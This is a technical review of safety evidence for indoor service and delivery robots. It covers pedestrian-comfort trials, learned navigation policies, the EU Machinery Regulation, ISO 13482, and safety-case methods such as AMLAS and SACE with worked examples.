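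One version of the controller responded to distance and the other to the projected time to collision, which is the distance to the person divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 2 m gap closes in two seconds at 1 m/s but in half a second at 4 m/s.

The time-based controller slowed down earlier than the distance-based one. On average it kept at least 0.99 m from the person, compared with 0.73 m, and the shortest time to collision was 1.01 seconds, compared with 0.58. The median comfort rating was 4 for the time-based controller and 3 for the distance-based one. Neither controller hit anyone in 320 runs.

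In the remaining runs, a person steered the robot by remote control at a fixed speed, although the volunteers believed it was driving itself. At 1.4 m/s, they found the remote-controlled runs slightly more comfortable than those with the time-based controller, even though the robot kept a similar distance and left less time to collision. They also rated the remote-controlled runs smoother. Jafari and colleagues suggest that smoothness explains the preference, but they could not say which features of a movement make it feel smooth.

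In the smaller study, Jafari and colleagues tested whether predicting the next two seconds helped. Ten young men each walked past the robot 20 times. Prediction made no significant difference to any of the four ratings, although a study of ten people could easily have missed a modest effect.

The time-based controllers nearly stopped just before they reached the person. Some volunteers took this for hesitation and reported more discomfort. Trautman and colleagues had seen similar confusion around a stationary robot. A test that records only distance would not reveal this problem. Slowing down earlier and more gradually might improve both safety and comfort.

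### Learned navigation in working buildings

Vaglio and colleagues tested their PPO policy on a TurtleBot 4 among five or six people walking indoors. They report that it succeeded in several experiments without further training, and that it avoided people early and stopped only when they blocked every way past. They don't report the number of runs, contacts or interventions. Van Der Meer and colleagues tested JESSI on two robots and also don't report these counts. These demonstrations show that the policies work outside the simulator, but they don't provide enough data to calculate a failure rate.

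*SACSoN* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2023) provides much more data. Over 24 days, its robots drove themselves through five office environments in three university buildings, using a trained policy that steered by camera. They covered 58.7 km in 75 hours and encountered people more than 4,000 times. That averages 0.22 m/s, far below walking pace.

To record close encounters, the team collected half of the data with a policy trained to approach people. A remote operator helped when the robot could not free itself after a collision. The robot asked for help roughly 24 times an hour on the first day and about once an hour (0.18 times per ten minutes) after five days of learning in the building. The robots' bumpers recorded collisions, but the study does not report how many occurred in the 75 hours.

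Hirose and colleagues then trained a policy to disturb people as little as possible. A second network predicts how a nearby person would walk if the robot carried out its plan and how they would walk if it stopped. Training penalises the policy for the difference between the two paths and for coming too close to the person. The researchers compared three policies in 15 runs each, over distances of 13 to 38 m, and asked pedestrians to walk around the robot.

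| Policy | Runs that reached the goal | Contacts with people | Contacts with objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on people | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| New method, ordinary encounters | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| New method, close encounters | 15 | 1 | 2 |

The improvement from 20 contacts to one is large, and the last row suggests that practice at close quarters is valuable. But the results would not justify using the policy on a ward. One contact in 15 runs is compatible with a true contact rate of up to 28% of runs, and these pedestrians knew about the robot and were cooperating.

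Industrial trials can also measure how often the safety system halts the robot. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) counted these protective stops while testing learned policies on a transport robot in a research and development centre. The original policy triggered an average of 5.7 stops per run, the most successful retrained version 1.5, and the most cautious one 0.7. In a dynamic scenario, the most successful version reached its goal in 83.3% of runs. Without the safety system, the policy might have caused a collision at each stop, so counting stops reveals problems that would otherwise stay hidden.

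Published averages can leave out the hardest conditions. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) compared learned policies among people in four situations, and ViNT collided in about half of its runs. The comparison left out a fifth situation, navigation in crowds, because every policy did worse there. The paper states this exclusion, but someone who saw only the average would not know about it.

Hospital tests often concern logistics. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) mentions a transport robot tested in three European hospitals and a six-month comparison of robot and manual delivery of drugs and specimens. It cautions that such results depend on the layout, the tasks and how staff hand over goods, so they do not transfer directly to another hospital.

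### People missing from the trials

The volunteers in the larger hallway study were aged 23 to 41, and most were already familiar with mobile robots. Those in the smaller study were young men from a mechanical engineering department. Students made up 80% of the 17 people who rated the policies of Hirose and colleagues. None of these studies reports including children, wheelchair users or people with poor sight.

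Every walker in LegNav has adult-sized shoes and legs 16 cm thick, which is a serious gap for a robot that relies on an ankle-height laser. A wheelchair user appears to the laser as wheels and footrests, a walking frame adds four thin legs to the usual two, and a small child's legs are thinner and closer together. Replacing legs with discs in training had a large effect, so a developer should not assume that the policy copes with any of these people until someone has tested it.

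People with poor sight may not notice a quiet robot in time to step aside, so tests in ghost mode would provide the closest simulated evidence for them. People in a hurry, such as a nurse running to an emergency, leave the robot less time to react. In Wolfram and colleagues' simulations, success had already fallen by almost half at normal walking pace.

Researchers have good reasons to keep frail patients and children away from an untested policy. But many wheelchair users and people with poor sight can give their own consent, and researchers could invite them once a robot has a reliable safety layer. In early tests, a dummy on a motorised base can stand in for a young child, though only along paths that the testers have thought of.

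## What certification requires: ISO 13482 and the EU Machinery Regulation

To sell a robot in Europe, a manufacturer must show that it meets the safety requirements of machinery law, usually by following standards. A good record in trials is not enough. Most of these rules were first developed for machines with a limited set of dangerous movements, such as saws and presses, so they concern individual hazards and the devices that guard against them. Manufacturers have a good reason not to rely on a trained policy for protection, because it comes under close scrutiny only if they do.

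### From a list of hazards to a CE mark

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It has no separate category for robots, but Mahler (2024) explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that they normally meet its definition of machinery, which covers linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system.

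The manufacturer has to carry out a risk assessment in five steps:

1. Set the limits of the robot's use, including foreseeable misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as a visitor sitting on the robot.
2. List the hazards and the situations in which they arise.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the injury and its probability.
4. Decide which risks need reducing.
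5. Reduce them in a fixed order, starting with safer design, then adding protective devices, and finally informing users about whatever risk remains.

For a robot that carries soup through a hospital ward, part of the result might look like this:

| Hazard | Safer design | Protective device | Information for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hits a patient | Lower top speed, soft cover | Laser-triggered stop | Keep the scanner window clean |
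| Soup burns someone | Closed container on a low shelf | Switch that prevents driving with the lid open | Do not carry open bowls |
| Robot falls down the stairs | Routes that avoid the stairwell | Edge sensor wired to the brakes | Test the sensor every week |
| Robot blocks a fire exit | Parking places away from exits | Brake release within easy reach | Show staff how to push it aside |

The fixed order matters for accidents like the one in Pocheon. A closed container is a design measure, so the manufacturer has to consider it before putting up a sign asking parents to watch their children.

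The manufacturer then tests the measures and compiles technical documentation, which authorities can ask to see for at least ten years. They can also request source code if they need it to check compliance. Source code may not help much with a trained policy, because the regulation defines it as software in a form that people can understand. The program that runs a network fits that definition, but the millions of weights that determine the robot's behaviour do not.

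Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the robot. Most machinery does not need an outside check. The law requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, only for certain listed categories. A CE mark on a service robot therefore does not prove that an independent body has certified it.

### How reliable a stop has to be

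The laser-triggered stop in the table is a safety function, so the manufacturer must decide how reliable it has to be. ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for service robots. The draft of its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (ISO, 2024), bases the required reliability on the severity of the injury, the probability of the hazardous event and the possibility of avoiding it. The risk from a heavy robot on a ward is high by all three measures, because it can knock over an older patient and break their hip, it passes patients all day, and some of them cannot step aside.

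The draft relies on ISO 13849-1, a general standard for control systems with five performance levels from a to e. If the assessment leads to level d, the rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours. Such a failure leaves the robot unable to stop for a person, but it causes an injury only if someone gets in the way before anyone notices the fault.

The limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. With invented but realistic failure rates for the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes, the total per hour is

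$$0.8 \times 10^{-7} + 0.2 \times 10^{-7} + 3.0 \times 10^{-7} = 4.0 \times 10^{-7}.$$

A rate of one dangerous failure in 2.5 million hours meets performance level d. At that rate, a fleet of 100 robots, each working 12 hours a day, would have one such failure every 5.7 years on average.

Engineers can calculate these rates because they know how the parts wear out and which faults the system detects itself. The Machinery Regulation also requires that the failure of a component in a protective device stops the moving parts or prevents them from starting. Dayoub and colleagues' stair sensors worked this way, since a broken wire triggered the emergency stop. Engineers can also easily test the finished function by placing test objects in the protective field, measuring the braking distance with the heaviest load, and unplugging the scanner to see whether the robot stops.

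Suppose a trained network has to detect people in camera images and trigger the stop. If it misses one person in 10,000 and the robot needs to stop for someone 20 times an hour, the stop fails 0.002 times an hour, or 2,000 times the limit for level d. The comparison is not exact, because these limits mainly describe random hardware faults. Engineers control software errors differently, by writing a detailed specification, tracing each part of the program to it, and reviewing and testing the code. But when a network misses a woman in a wheelchair, the hardware is working and the program is running as written, so a reviewer could not have found the error by reading the code.

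The alternative is to demonstrate the rate by counting failures in operation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours without a dangerous failure. The fleet of 100 robots would need almost seven years to accumulate those hours, and retraining the detector during that time would weaken the evidence.

A navigation policy fits the scheme even worse than a detector. The specification for the stop is simply that the robot must brake whenever something enters the field, but nobody has an equally simple one for good steering. Passing 40 cm from a patient may be unavoidable in a doorway and reckless in an open ward, so an engineer cannot count the policy's dangerous failures without judging each situation.

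### ISO 13482 and its second edition

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. The second edition covers service robots in both personal and professional use, so the maker of a robot that delivers food in restaurants no longer has to decide whether it counts as a personal care robot.

ISO's catalogue lists *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* as a draft in the approval phase that will replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025. A webinar by the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to "the updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard", which suggests that the new edition has been published or soon will be. The details below come from the 2024 draft and may differ in the published text.

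The draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and robots that use lifts. The draft does not apply to medical devices, driverless industrial trucks or robots faster than 20 km/h. A manufacturer of hospital transport robots therefore has to check first whether its product counts as a service robot or an industrial truck.

The draft has a separate clause on autonomous decisions and actions, which follows the same sequence as for most other hazards: safer design, safeguards, information for users, and verification and validation. A manufacturer can reduce the risk from wrong decisions by making them rarer or by limiting their effects. With a trained policy, it is far easier to demonstrate that the effects are limited, which is an argument for a stop that is separate from the policy. The clause is about one page long, while the mandatory annex on the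 performance of safety functions is 17 pages.

The draft also has separate clauses for collisions and for physical contact during interaction. It defines allowed contact as any contact that the manufacturer permits. The maker of a guide robot might permit a hand on the handle but not a bumper against an ankle. The manufacturer must still keep the risk from permitted contact acceptable.

ISO's requirements for functional safety, which is the reliable working of safety functions, build on standards for industrial machinery. One of these standards contains data on how fast people approach machines. A footnote in the draft requires manufacturers who use the data to consider whether the data suit the robot's users, especially older people and children. This warning is sensible because a running child can exceed the speed limit assumed in the Bosch and Munich study.

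*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, by Salvini and colleagues, argues that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 cannot guarantee people's safety in public because it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders and implicitly assumes that public spaces have the same hazards as homes and offices. According to the paper, the standard neglects crowds, social norms about distance, and people's misbehaviour. Crowds can make a robot freeze or lose its position, a robot that ignores norms may drive between two people who are talking, and children may block a robot or try to ride on it. The criticism applies to many indoor robots, because hospital entrances and restaurants are public spaces.

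The second edition probably addresses only part of this. The draft has clauses on people's awareness of the robot, on localisation and navigation, and on moving the robot in an emergency, all of which matter in a crowd. But none of the main changes ISO lists concerns crowds, social norms or misbehaviour. The Machinery Regulation partly covers misbehaviour, because it requires the risk assessment to include predictable misuse whether or not a standard mentions it.

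The main North American standard for these robots is UL 3300, which Intertek covers in the same webinar, alongside the influence of software and AI on safety. A manufacturer that wants to sell a robot with a trained person detector in both the EU and North America may find that evidence accepted under one standard does not satisfy an assessor under the other.

Following ISO 13482 is voluntary in Europe. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a robot that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Without that reference, the presumption does not apply. The Commission was still preparing its first decision to list standards under the new regulation in April 2026, according to draft minutes of its Machinery Expert Group (2026).

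### Rules for robots that drive themselves

The Machinery Regulation introduces requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which performs its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. This includes robots that steer themselves along corridors. Depending on the risk assessment, such a robot must work in an enclosed zone with guards, carry devices that detect nearby people and obstacles, or both.

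Mahler suggests that a hospital could restrict transport robots to areas such as the pharmacy or laboratory wing, where trained staff work and few patients go. In corridors and waiting rooms, the robots need to detect people. The legal text refers to detecting "any human" who could be at risk. This is hard to meet with a scanner that measures in one flat plane, because it misses anything below the beam, such as a student's outstretched legs.

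Where relevant, the robot also needs a supervisory function for remote monitoring. The supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area directly or indirectly. If the function is not active, the robot must not be able to operate. Mahler points out that the regulation does not specify when supervision is necessary or how to staff it. Under this rule, a robot in a building with poor wireless coverage could also lose its connection and stop in front of a fire exit. The manufacturer has to prevent that as well, since a network failure must not create a hazardous situation.

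Some of the other requirements cover the kinds of incidents that have already happened. A robot must not endanger people while travelling to its charger; Dayoub's robot mistook a vending machine for its charging station. Manufacturers must also consider the psychological stress of sharing a space with a machine, such as the fright that the woman in Macau experienced.

### What counts as self-evolving behaviour

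The EU Machinery Regulation lists six categories of machinery that always require third-party assessment. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning for a safety function, and machinery that contains such systems. Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation does not explicitly define self-evolving behaviour. Manufacturers therefore disagree about whether the term covers a network that stopped learning before it was sold.

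On the narrow reading, the phrase covers only systems that continue to learn after the sale. This is the natural meaning, because a network with fixed weights does not evolve by itself. The recitals, which come before the articles and give the reasons for them, also state that the third-party rules should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving". Another recital describes machinery that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. The technical requirements' ban on hazardous changes to settings also covers the machine's "learning phase", which suggests learning in use.

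The broad reading includes any trained model that performs a safety function. The recitals exempt software that is incapable of learning and is also "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", but a trained network is not programmed in that sense. The recitals justify the stricter treatment on the grounds that these systems are opaque, autonomous, connected and dependent on data. A network with fixed weights is just as opaque, and its behaviour still depends on its training data. A detector trained on data without wheelchairs may miss wheelchair users as soon as it is deployed, even though its weights have not changed.

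Intertek warns that the term covers much more than many technologists assume. Mahler's position is less clear. He describes robots that learn from past encounters, but his example of a component that needs third-party assessment is an emergency stop that uses machine learning, and he does not mention learning after the sale. The wording better supports the narrow reading, but the lawmakers' reasons fit the broad one better. A cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body, because a robot sold without one would lack a required assessment if the broad reading prevails.

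Official guidance could settle much of this in practice, although it is not legally binding. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an account by the safety software company IBF Solutions, reports that the Machinery Expert Group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, less than three months before the regulation was due to take effect. The chapters cover cybersecurity and control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet agreed on AI safety functions, and their text on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished.

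The disagreement matters less if a supplier sells the trained detector separately, because the detector then also falls into another listed category, protective devices that detect people. The Machinery Expert Group minutes confirm that the manufacturer of such a device needs a notified body unless it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the regulation. The supplier would therefore probably need a notified body on either reading.

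That category has no equivalent for a detector that a robot maker trains and builds into its own robot. On the narrow reading, no independent party would have to examine the detector.

Systems with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to record safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for a year. Mahler sees a practical difficulty with the movement space, because the hospital that uses the robot often decides where it goes and later changes that decision.

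Retraining a robot's navigation policy after the sale may require a new conformity assessment. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include software updates that it foresees. An unforeseen change may be a substantial modification, in which case whoever made it must carry out a new conformity assessment. To qualify, the change must create a hazard or increase a risk, and it must also make new protective measures necessary, such as additional guards or protective devices. For example, a robot might pass patients 20 cm closer than before after a hospital retrains its policy on the hospital's own recordings. If the existing scanner and brakes still provide enough protection, the hospital may not need a new assessment, even though the earlier trials no longer reflect how the robot behaves.

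### Machinery and the AI Act

When Mahler wrote, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to apply in full to trained safety components in machinery. He pointed out that some of its duties overlapped with those in the Machinery Regulation. For example, both required records to be kept, for at least six months under the AI Act and for one year under the Machinery Regulation.

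In July 2026 the European Union removed most of this overlap through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to AI in machinery. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety commission for standards, says the change was proposed late and remained contentious for a long time.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces the amendment, which requires them to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Such reporting would be especially useful for indoor robots, because it is hard to judge a fleet's safety without a record of injuries.

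Manufacturers will have to work without these detailed requirements from January 2027 until the new rules apply, which may be more than 18 months later. In the meantime, they can use standards written for the AI Act, and EUROGIP stresses that existing machinery safety requirements apply in full. It also cautions that the actual protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

The amended AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does, including any component whose malfunction endangers people's health and safety. A navigation policy would seem to qualify, since a malfunction could steer the robot into patients. But the policy counts as high-risk only if it also belongs to a product that requires third-party assessment. A robot with a conventional laser-triggered stop normally does not require one, so its policy would probably not be subject to the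 new requirements either.

### A scanner or a camera to trigger the stop

A manufacturer can take advantage of this when it designs the robot. Suppose two delivery robots steer with the same trained policy. One has a certified laser scanner that stops it, while the other uses a camera and a trained person detector that the manufacturer developed itself.

| | Laser scanner triggers the stop | Trained detector triggers the stop |
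|---|---|---|
| Trained parts in the safety function | None | The detector |
| Evidence needed for the stop | Failure rates, fault tests, braking distances | The same, plus detection tests with many kinds of people, clothing and lighting |
| Notified body for the trained part | Not required | Required on the broad reading only |
| Likely gaps | Feet below the beam, people leaning over the robot | People unlike those in the training data |

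The robot with the scanner is much easier to certify and, for ordinary collisions, easier to trust. The scanner reacts to a wheelchair as readily as to a leg, whereas the detector may not have learned to recognize a wheelchair. But a good camera system could detect feet near the floor, or slow the robot for someone with a walking frame but not for a waste bin.

A manufacturer could combine a trained detector with a scanner by letting the detector slow the robot early, much as SICK's warning fields do, while the scanner still triggers the stop. The manufacturer must then show that the robot is safe enough even when the detector misses everyone. It also has to check that false alarms do no harm, because a robot carrying soup may spill it if it brakes hard for a poster of a person.

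The scanner's safety function does not cover several harms, such as soup spilled by hard braking, a patient walking into the stationary robot, and the fright of finding it close behind. Near misses can also cause falls. For example, if the protective field extends 20 cm to each side and the policy steers the robot past a patient with a walking frame 30 cm away, the scanner does not react, but the patient may flinch and fall.

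The manufacturer's risk assessment must still cover these harms. A closed container keeps the soup from spilling, and the hospital can keep the robot out of certain wards, but keeping a comfortable distance from a frail patient depends on the policy. If the manufacturer names the policy's behaviour as the protective measure against such falls, the policy has a safety function, and the manufacturer must show that it performs that function reliably enough. On the broad reading, the manufacturer also needs a notified body.

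It is cheaper for a manufacturer to treat the policy as a convenience feature, put a warning in the manual and rely on the scanner for everything else. The robot may therefore carry a CE mark without anyone having tested how it passes patients with walking frames. A hospital that wants to know this should ask for trials with such patients.

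## Arguing that a corridor robot is safe: the York method

A buyer who asks for more than a CE mark may receive brake measurements, solver results, trial records and a list of hazards, which were produced to answer different questions. A safety case connects this evidence. Its writers start with one claim about one robot in one place and divide it into smaller claims until a test, a proof or an inspection can support each one.

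### Why a test score is not enough

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. The main claim is at the top and the evidence at the bottom, with assumptions and operating conditions noted beside the claims that depend on them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that standards and regulations already require safety cases for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control.

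The York method separates claims about safety from claims about performance, because safety depends on the system around the trained component, where the robot works and the hazards there. A policy's success rate, however many trials it comes from, does not show whether the brakes hold with a full load or whether staff can push the robot away from a fire door. A safety case needs separate evidence for each. It can still fail if, for example, the braking test used an empty robot and nobody noticed, but the argument tree at least puts that test next to the claim about loaded robots, which makes the mismatch easier to spot.

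### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for assuring the safety of trained components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. A hypothetical office delivery robot can illustrate the stages. Its corridor has a blind corner where a side passage joins. The robot has to stay away from the wall there because its laser scanner covers less of the passage from close to the wall.

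1. **Scoping** produces the safety requirements for the trained component, in terms that would suit any technology. Here, the robot must pass the corner at least 60 cm from the wall.
2. **Requirements** turns these into something measurable, including the conditions under which it must hold. The policy might have to keep the 60 cm in 99.9% of passes, with or without people in the corridor and at any permitted load.
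3. **Data management** produces separate data for training, internal testing and verification, with a report on whether they are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.
4. **Model learning** produces the trained model, a log of the developers' choices and the internal test results.
5. **Verification** produces results from data that the developers did not use, under the control of people independent of them.
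6. **Deployment** produces tests of the model in the real robot, a record of the assumptions behind it and a plan for monitoring them.

Each stage also adds its part of the written argument, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

AMLAS was designed for models that learn from labelled examples. A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data as it drives, so there is no fixed data set to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the third stage to produce three plans instead, for training, internal testing and verification. The developers are not allowed to see the verification plan while they work.

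### How SACE covers the rest of the robot

AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole robot as given. Engineers can derive them with its companion, SACE. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages, from defining the operating conditions to verifying the finished system.

The description of the environment has to be detailed enough to reveal hazards. In one of the method's examples, an office robot's engineers list only "walls" and "doors". The list must also include their materials, because a laser may not detect translucent walls or doors.

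The engineers break each interaction scenario into decisions. At each decision they compare what is actually there, what the robot believes is there and what it could do. If an object is in the way, driving on leads to a collision whether or not the robot has detected the object, and slowing down only makes the collision less severe. Stopping may obstruct other people, so the engineers treat a halted robot as a possible hazard too.

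Fallback behaviour depends on what has gone wrong. After a fault, a robot may continue under tighter limits, like a shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors and drives slowly to a safe place. A robot that leaves its operating conditions has to detect this first, then follow a strategy chosen in advance to minimise the risk. It may detect the exit late, detect one that hasn't happened, or switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside".

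Handing control to a person is often a poor strategy. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking control from an automated car. A receptionist watching a screen cannot react in time to protect someone when a robot has one second to stop, but she can send a colleague to move a robot that is stuck.

UK regulators want similar evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Participants discussed evidence including explicit assumptions, fallback modes, physical as well as simulated tests, and tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. The workshop dealt with inspection robots at sites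 such as railways and nuclear plants, but an office robot's safety layer needs the same independence. A tester can check this by replacing the policy with a program that always commands full speed ahead.

### A constructed case for an office corridor

The following case and all its measurements are invented. The robot weighs 60 kg and carries up to 20 kg of parcels in a closed box. The top claim is that the robot is safe enough to deliver parcels along one office corridor during working hours.

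Under the operating conditions, the robot travels at up to 0.8 m/s on level, dry carpet in a corridor 2 m wide, among adults or accompanied children. The corridor has one blind corner and ends at a fire door.

"Safe enough" also needs a definition, which SACE leaves to others. The office might require the robot to be no more dangerous than the hand-pushed trolley it replaces, but a trolley's safety depends on who pushes it. Comparing automated cars with human drivers raises the same problem. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK consultation that offered three ways to make that comparison, none of which won a majority.

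| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping:** the robot is at rest before it can hit anyone in view | Scanner fault tests; braking tests on this carpet | People approach at up to 1.5 m/s and cross the laser beam | A stop from 0.8 m/s that takes more than 0.48 m, or a foot the scanner misses |
| **Unseen people:** the same holds for anyone leaving the side passage | Measured sightline; tests of the speed limit at the corner; records of distance from the wall | People come into view at least 1.2 m away | Boxes stacked at the corner, or someone too fast for the limit |
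| **Load:** parcels do not lengthen the stop or tip the robot over | Braking and tilt tests with 20 kg | The built-in scale prevents driving with more | An overweight load that the scale accepts |
| **Blocked exits:** the robot stays clear of the fire door, and staff can push it aside | Tests of a floor marker that stops it; evacuation drills | The marker works when the robot is lost | The robot standing at the door, or a drill in which nobody can move it |
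| **Changes:** nobody alters the robot or corridor without a review | Software records; monthly inspections | Staff report new furniture and new uses | An unrecorded software version or partition |

The stopping claim rests on a certified laser scanner and brakes that work independently of the policy. With a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 1 m/s², a robot moving at 0.8 m/s takes one second to stop and travels 0.48 m. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time, so the protective field has to reach 1.98 m, plus the usual supplements.

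If the robot carries an extra 20 kg and the brakes apply the same force, deceleration falls to 0.8 m/s², the robot needs 0.56 m and 1.2 s to stop, and the field has to be 38 cm longer. The braking test therefore supports the stopping claim only if the scale works.

At the blind corner, let $v$ be the robot's speed, $w$ the speed of a person walking straight at it, and $s$ the gap between them when the person comes into view. The robot is at rest before they meet if

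$$0.2v + \frac{v^2}{2} + w(0.2 + v) \le s.$$

The first two terms are the robot's stopping distance, and the third is how far the person walks meanwhile. With $s = 1.2$ m, a limit of 0.4 m/s protects people who walk at up to 1.7 m/s. If a camera then records an employee jogging out of the passage at 2.5 m/s, that observation defeats the claim, even though the robot has hit nobody. Lowering the limit to 0.2 m/s protects people moving at up to 2.85 m/s and adds 7.5 seconds to a 3 m stretch, which is a short delay for a parcel delivery.

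The claim about unseen people also depends on the trained policy. If the policy cuts the corner and passes 30 cm from the wall, the sightline might shrink to 0.8 m, and the same limit would protect only people moving at 1.85 m/s or slower. The robot therefore needs an AMLAS argument as well as a good scanner. By the zero-failure bound, showing that the policy keeps its distance from the wall in 99.9% of passes takes about 3,000 passes without a failure, or 38 working days at 80 passes a day. The engineers could instead add a simple check that stops the robot at the corner whenever the laser measures less than 60 cm to the wall. The safety claim would then no longer depend on the policy, but the robot might halt more often, and the engineers would have to recheck the blocked-exit claim.

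### What SMIRK's complete case contains

Published cases show how much work this takes. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. Its radar finds objects on a collision course, a trained network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network, the filter, rejects images unlike the training data. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS case for the pedestrian detector. They believed it was the first comprehensive use of the method by anyone other than its creators.

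The safety case is large even though the operating conditions are very restricted. It has 34 artefacts, including requirements, data specifications, design records, test results and the argument itself. The table gives four of the performance requirements and the results on the verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
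| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Groups of five frames with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone raised too many false alarms, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. Adding the filter solved that problem, and the system met every requirement. But on the independent verification data, the filter also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian. All of these pedestrians were within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were men. The published results do not explain this, though one or two of the simulated people may have fallen outside what the filter recognised as familiar. The filter had rejected only 21 correctly detected pedestrians on the internal test images, so the developers' own tests had almost entirely missed this weakness.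 The system still passed verification because its average results met the requirements.

Averages also hid the results for partly concealed pedestrians, who appeared in only 0.5% of the verification images. With the filter, the system missed 22% of them. Partly concealed people are the most important group for a robot at a blind corner, so its safety case would need a separate requirement for them.

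In system tests, the car hit the pedestrian in two of 25 scenarios, although the detector recognised the pedestrian in the first possible frame every time. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had too little room to stop. A complete safety case for a trained component is therefore only part of the safety case for the whole vehicle.

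Borg and colleagues found other gaps. Their non-pedestrian examples were simulated cones, spheres and other basic shapes, so the false-alarm rate is limited evidence of how often false alarms would occur on real streets. The measures for evaluating object detectors were hard to interpret without training. They also had to choose the final model with a formula that weighed missed pedestrians against false alarms, and they stress that the whole team has to agree on this safety decision.

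### A navigation policy that did not pass

Imrie and colleagues applied their version of AMLAS to a task closer to the corridor robot's. A simulated wheeled vehicle had to deliver goods while avoiding one obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. The simulation included no people. The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, hit the obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in the zones.

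The vehicle succeeded in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 trials and appeared to meet all three requirements. The independent team then ran 250 missions that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6%, and the average time in the zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the policy had failed two requirements in these missions, and recommended returning to the third stage.

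That was the right decision, but neither verdict is as well supported as it appears. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of 57.7%, so it does not establish a rate of at least 60%. A policy that meets the requirement could also score 57.6% in 250 trials through bad luck. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the team compared it with averages. The average in the ordinary verification trials was 15.5 steps, and some missions could have lasted far longer.

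The published formulas also mistakenly use the code for a collision in the success requirement and the code for reaching the goal in the collision requirement. Taken literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably only in the text. In the safety case for a real robot, though, a solver could prove the wrong formula without anyone noticing. SACE requires a written justification that each formal property matches the original requirement, and a second reader should check it.

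### Objections to safety cases

Critics worry most that a team will decide to deploy the robot before writing the argument. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms, along with too little guidance on building good arguments and too much reliance on the culture of regulation.

Advocates can reply that both York methods start before the system exists, and that independent people verify the result. Writing down the observations that would defeat each claim also helps, because a team cannot easily explain away the jogging employee if it named her speed in advance. These measures reduce the bias but do not remove it, because the manufacturer usually pays the reviewers and chooses what they see. For high-risk systems, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that design reviewers may have to come from another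 organisation. A hospital or office could go further and appoint its own reviewers.

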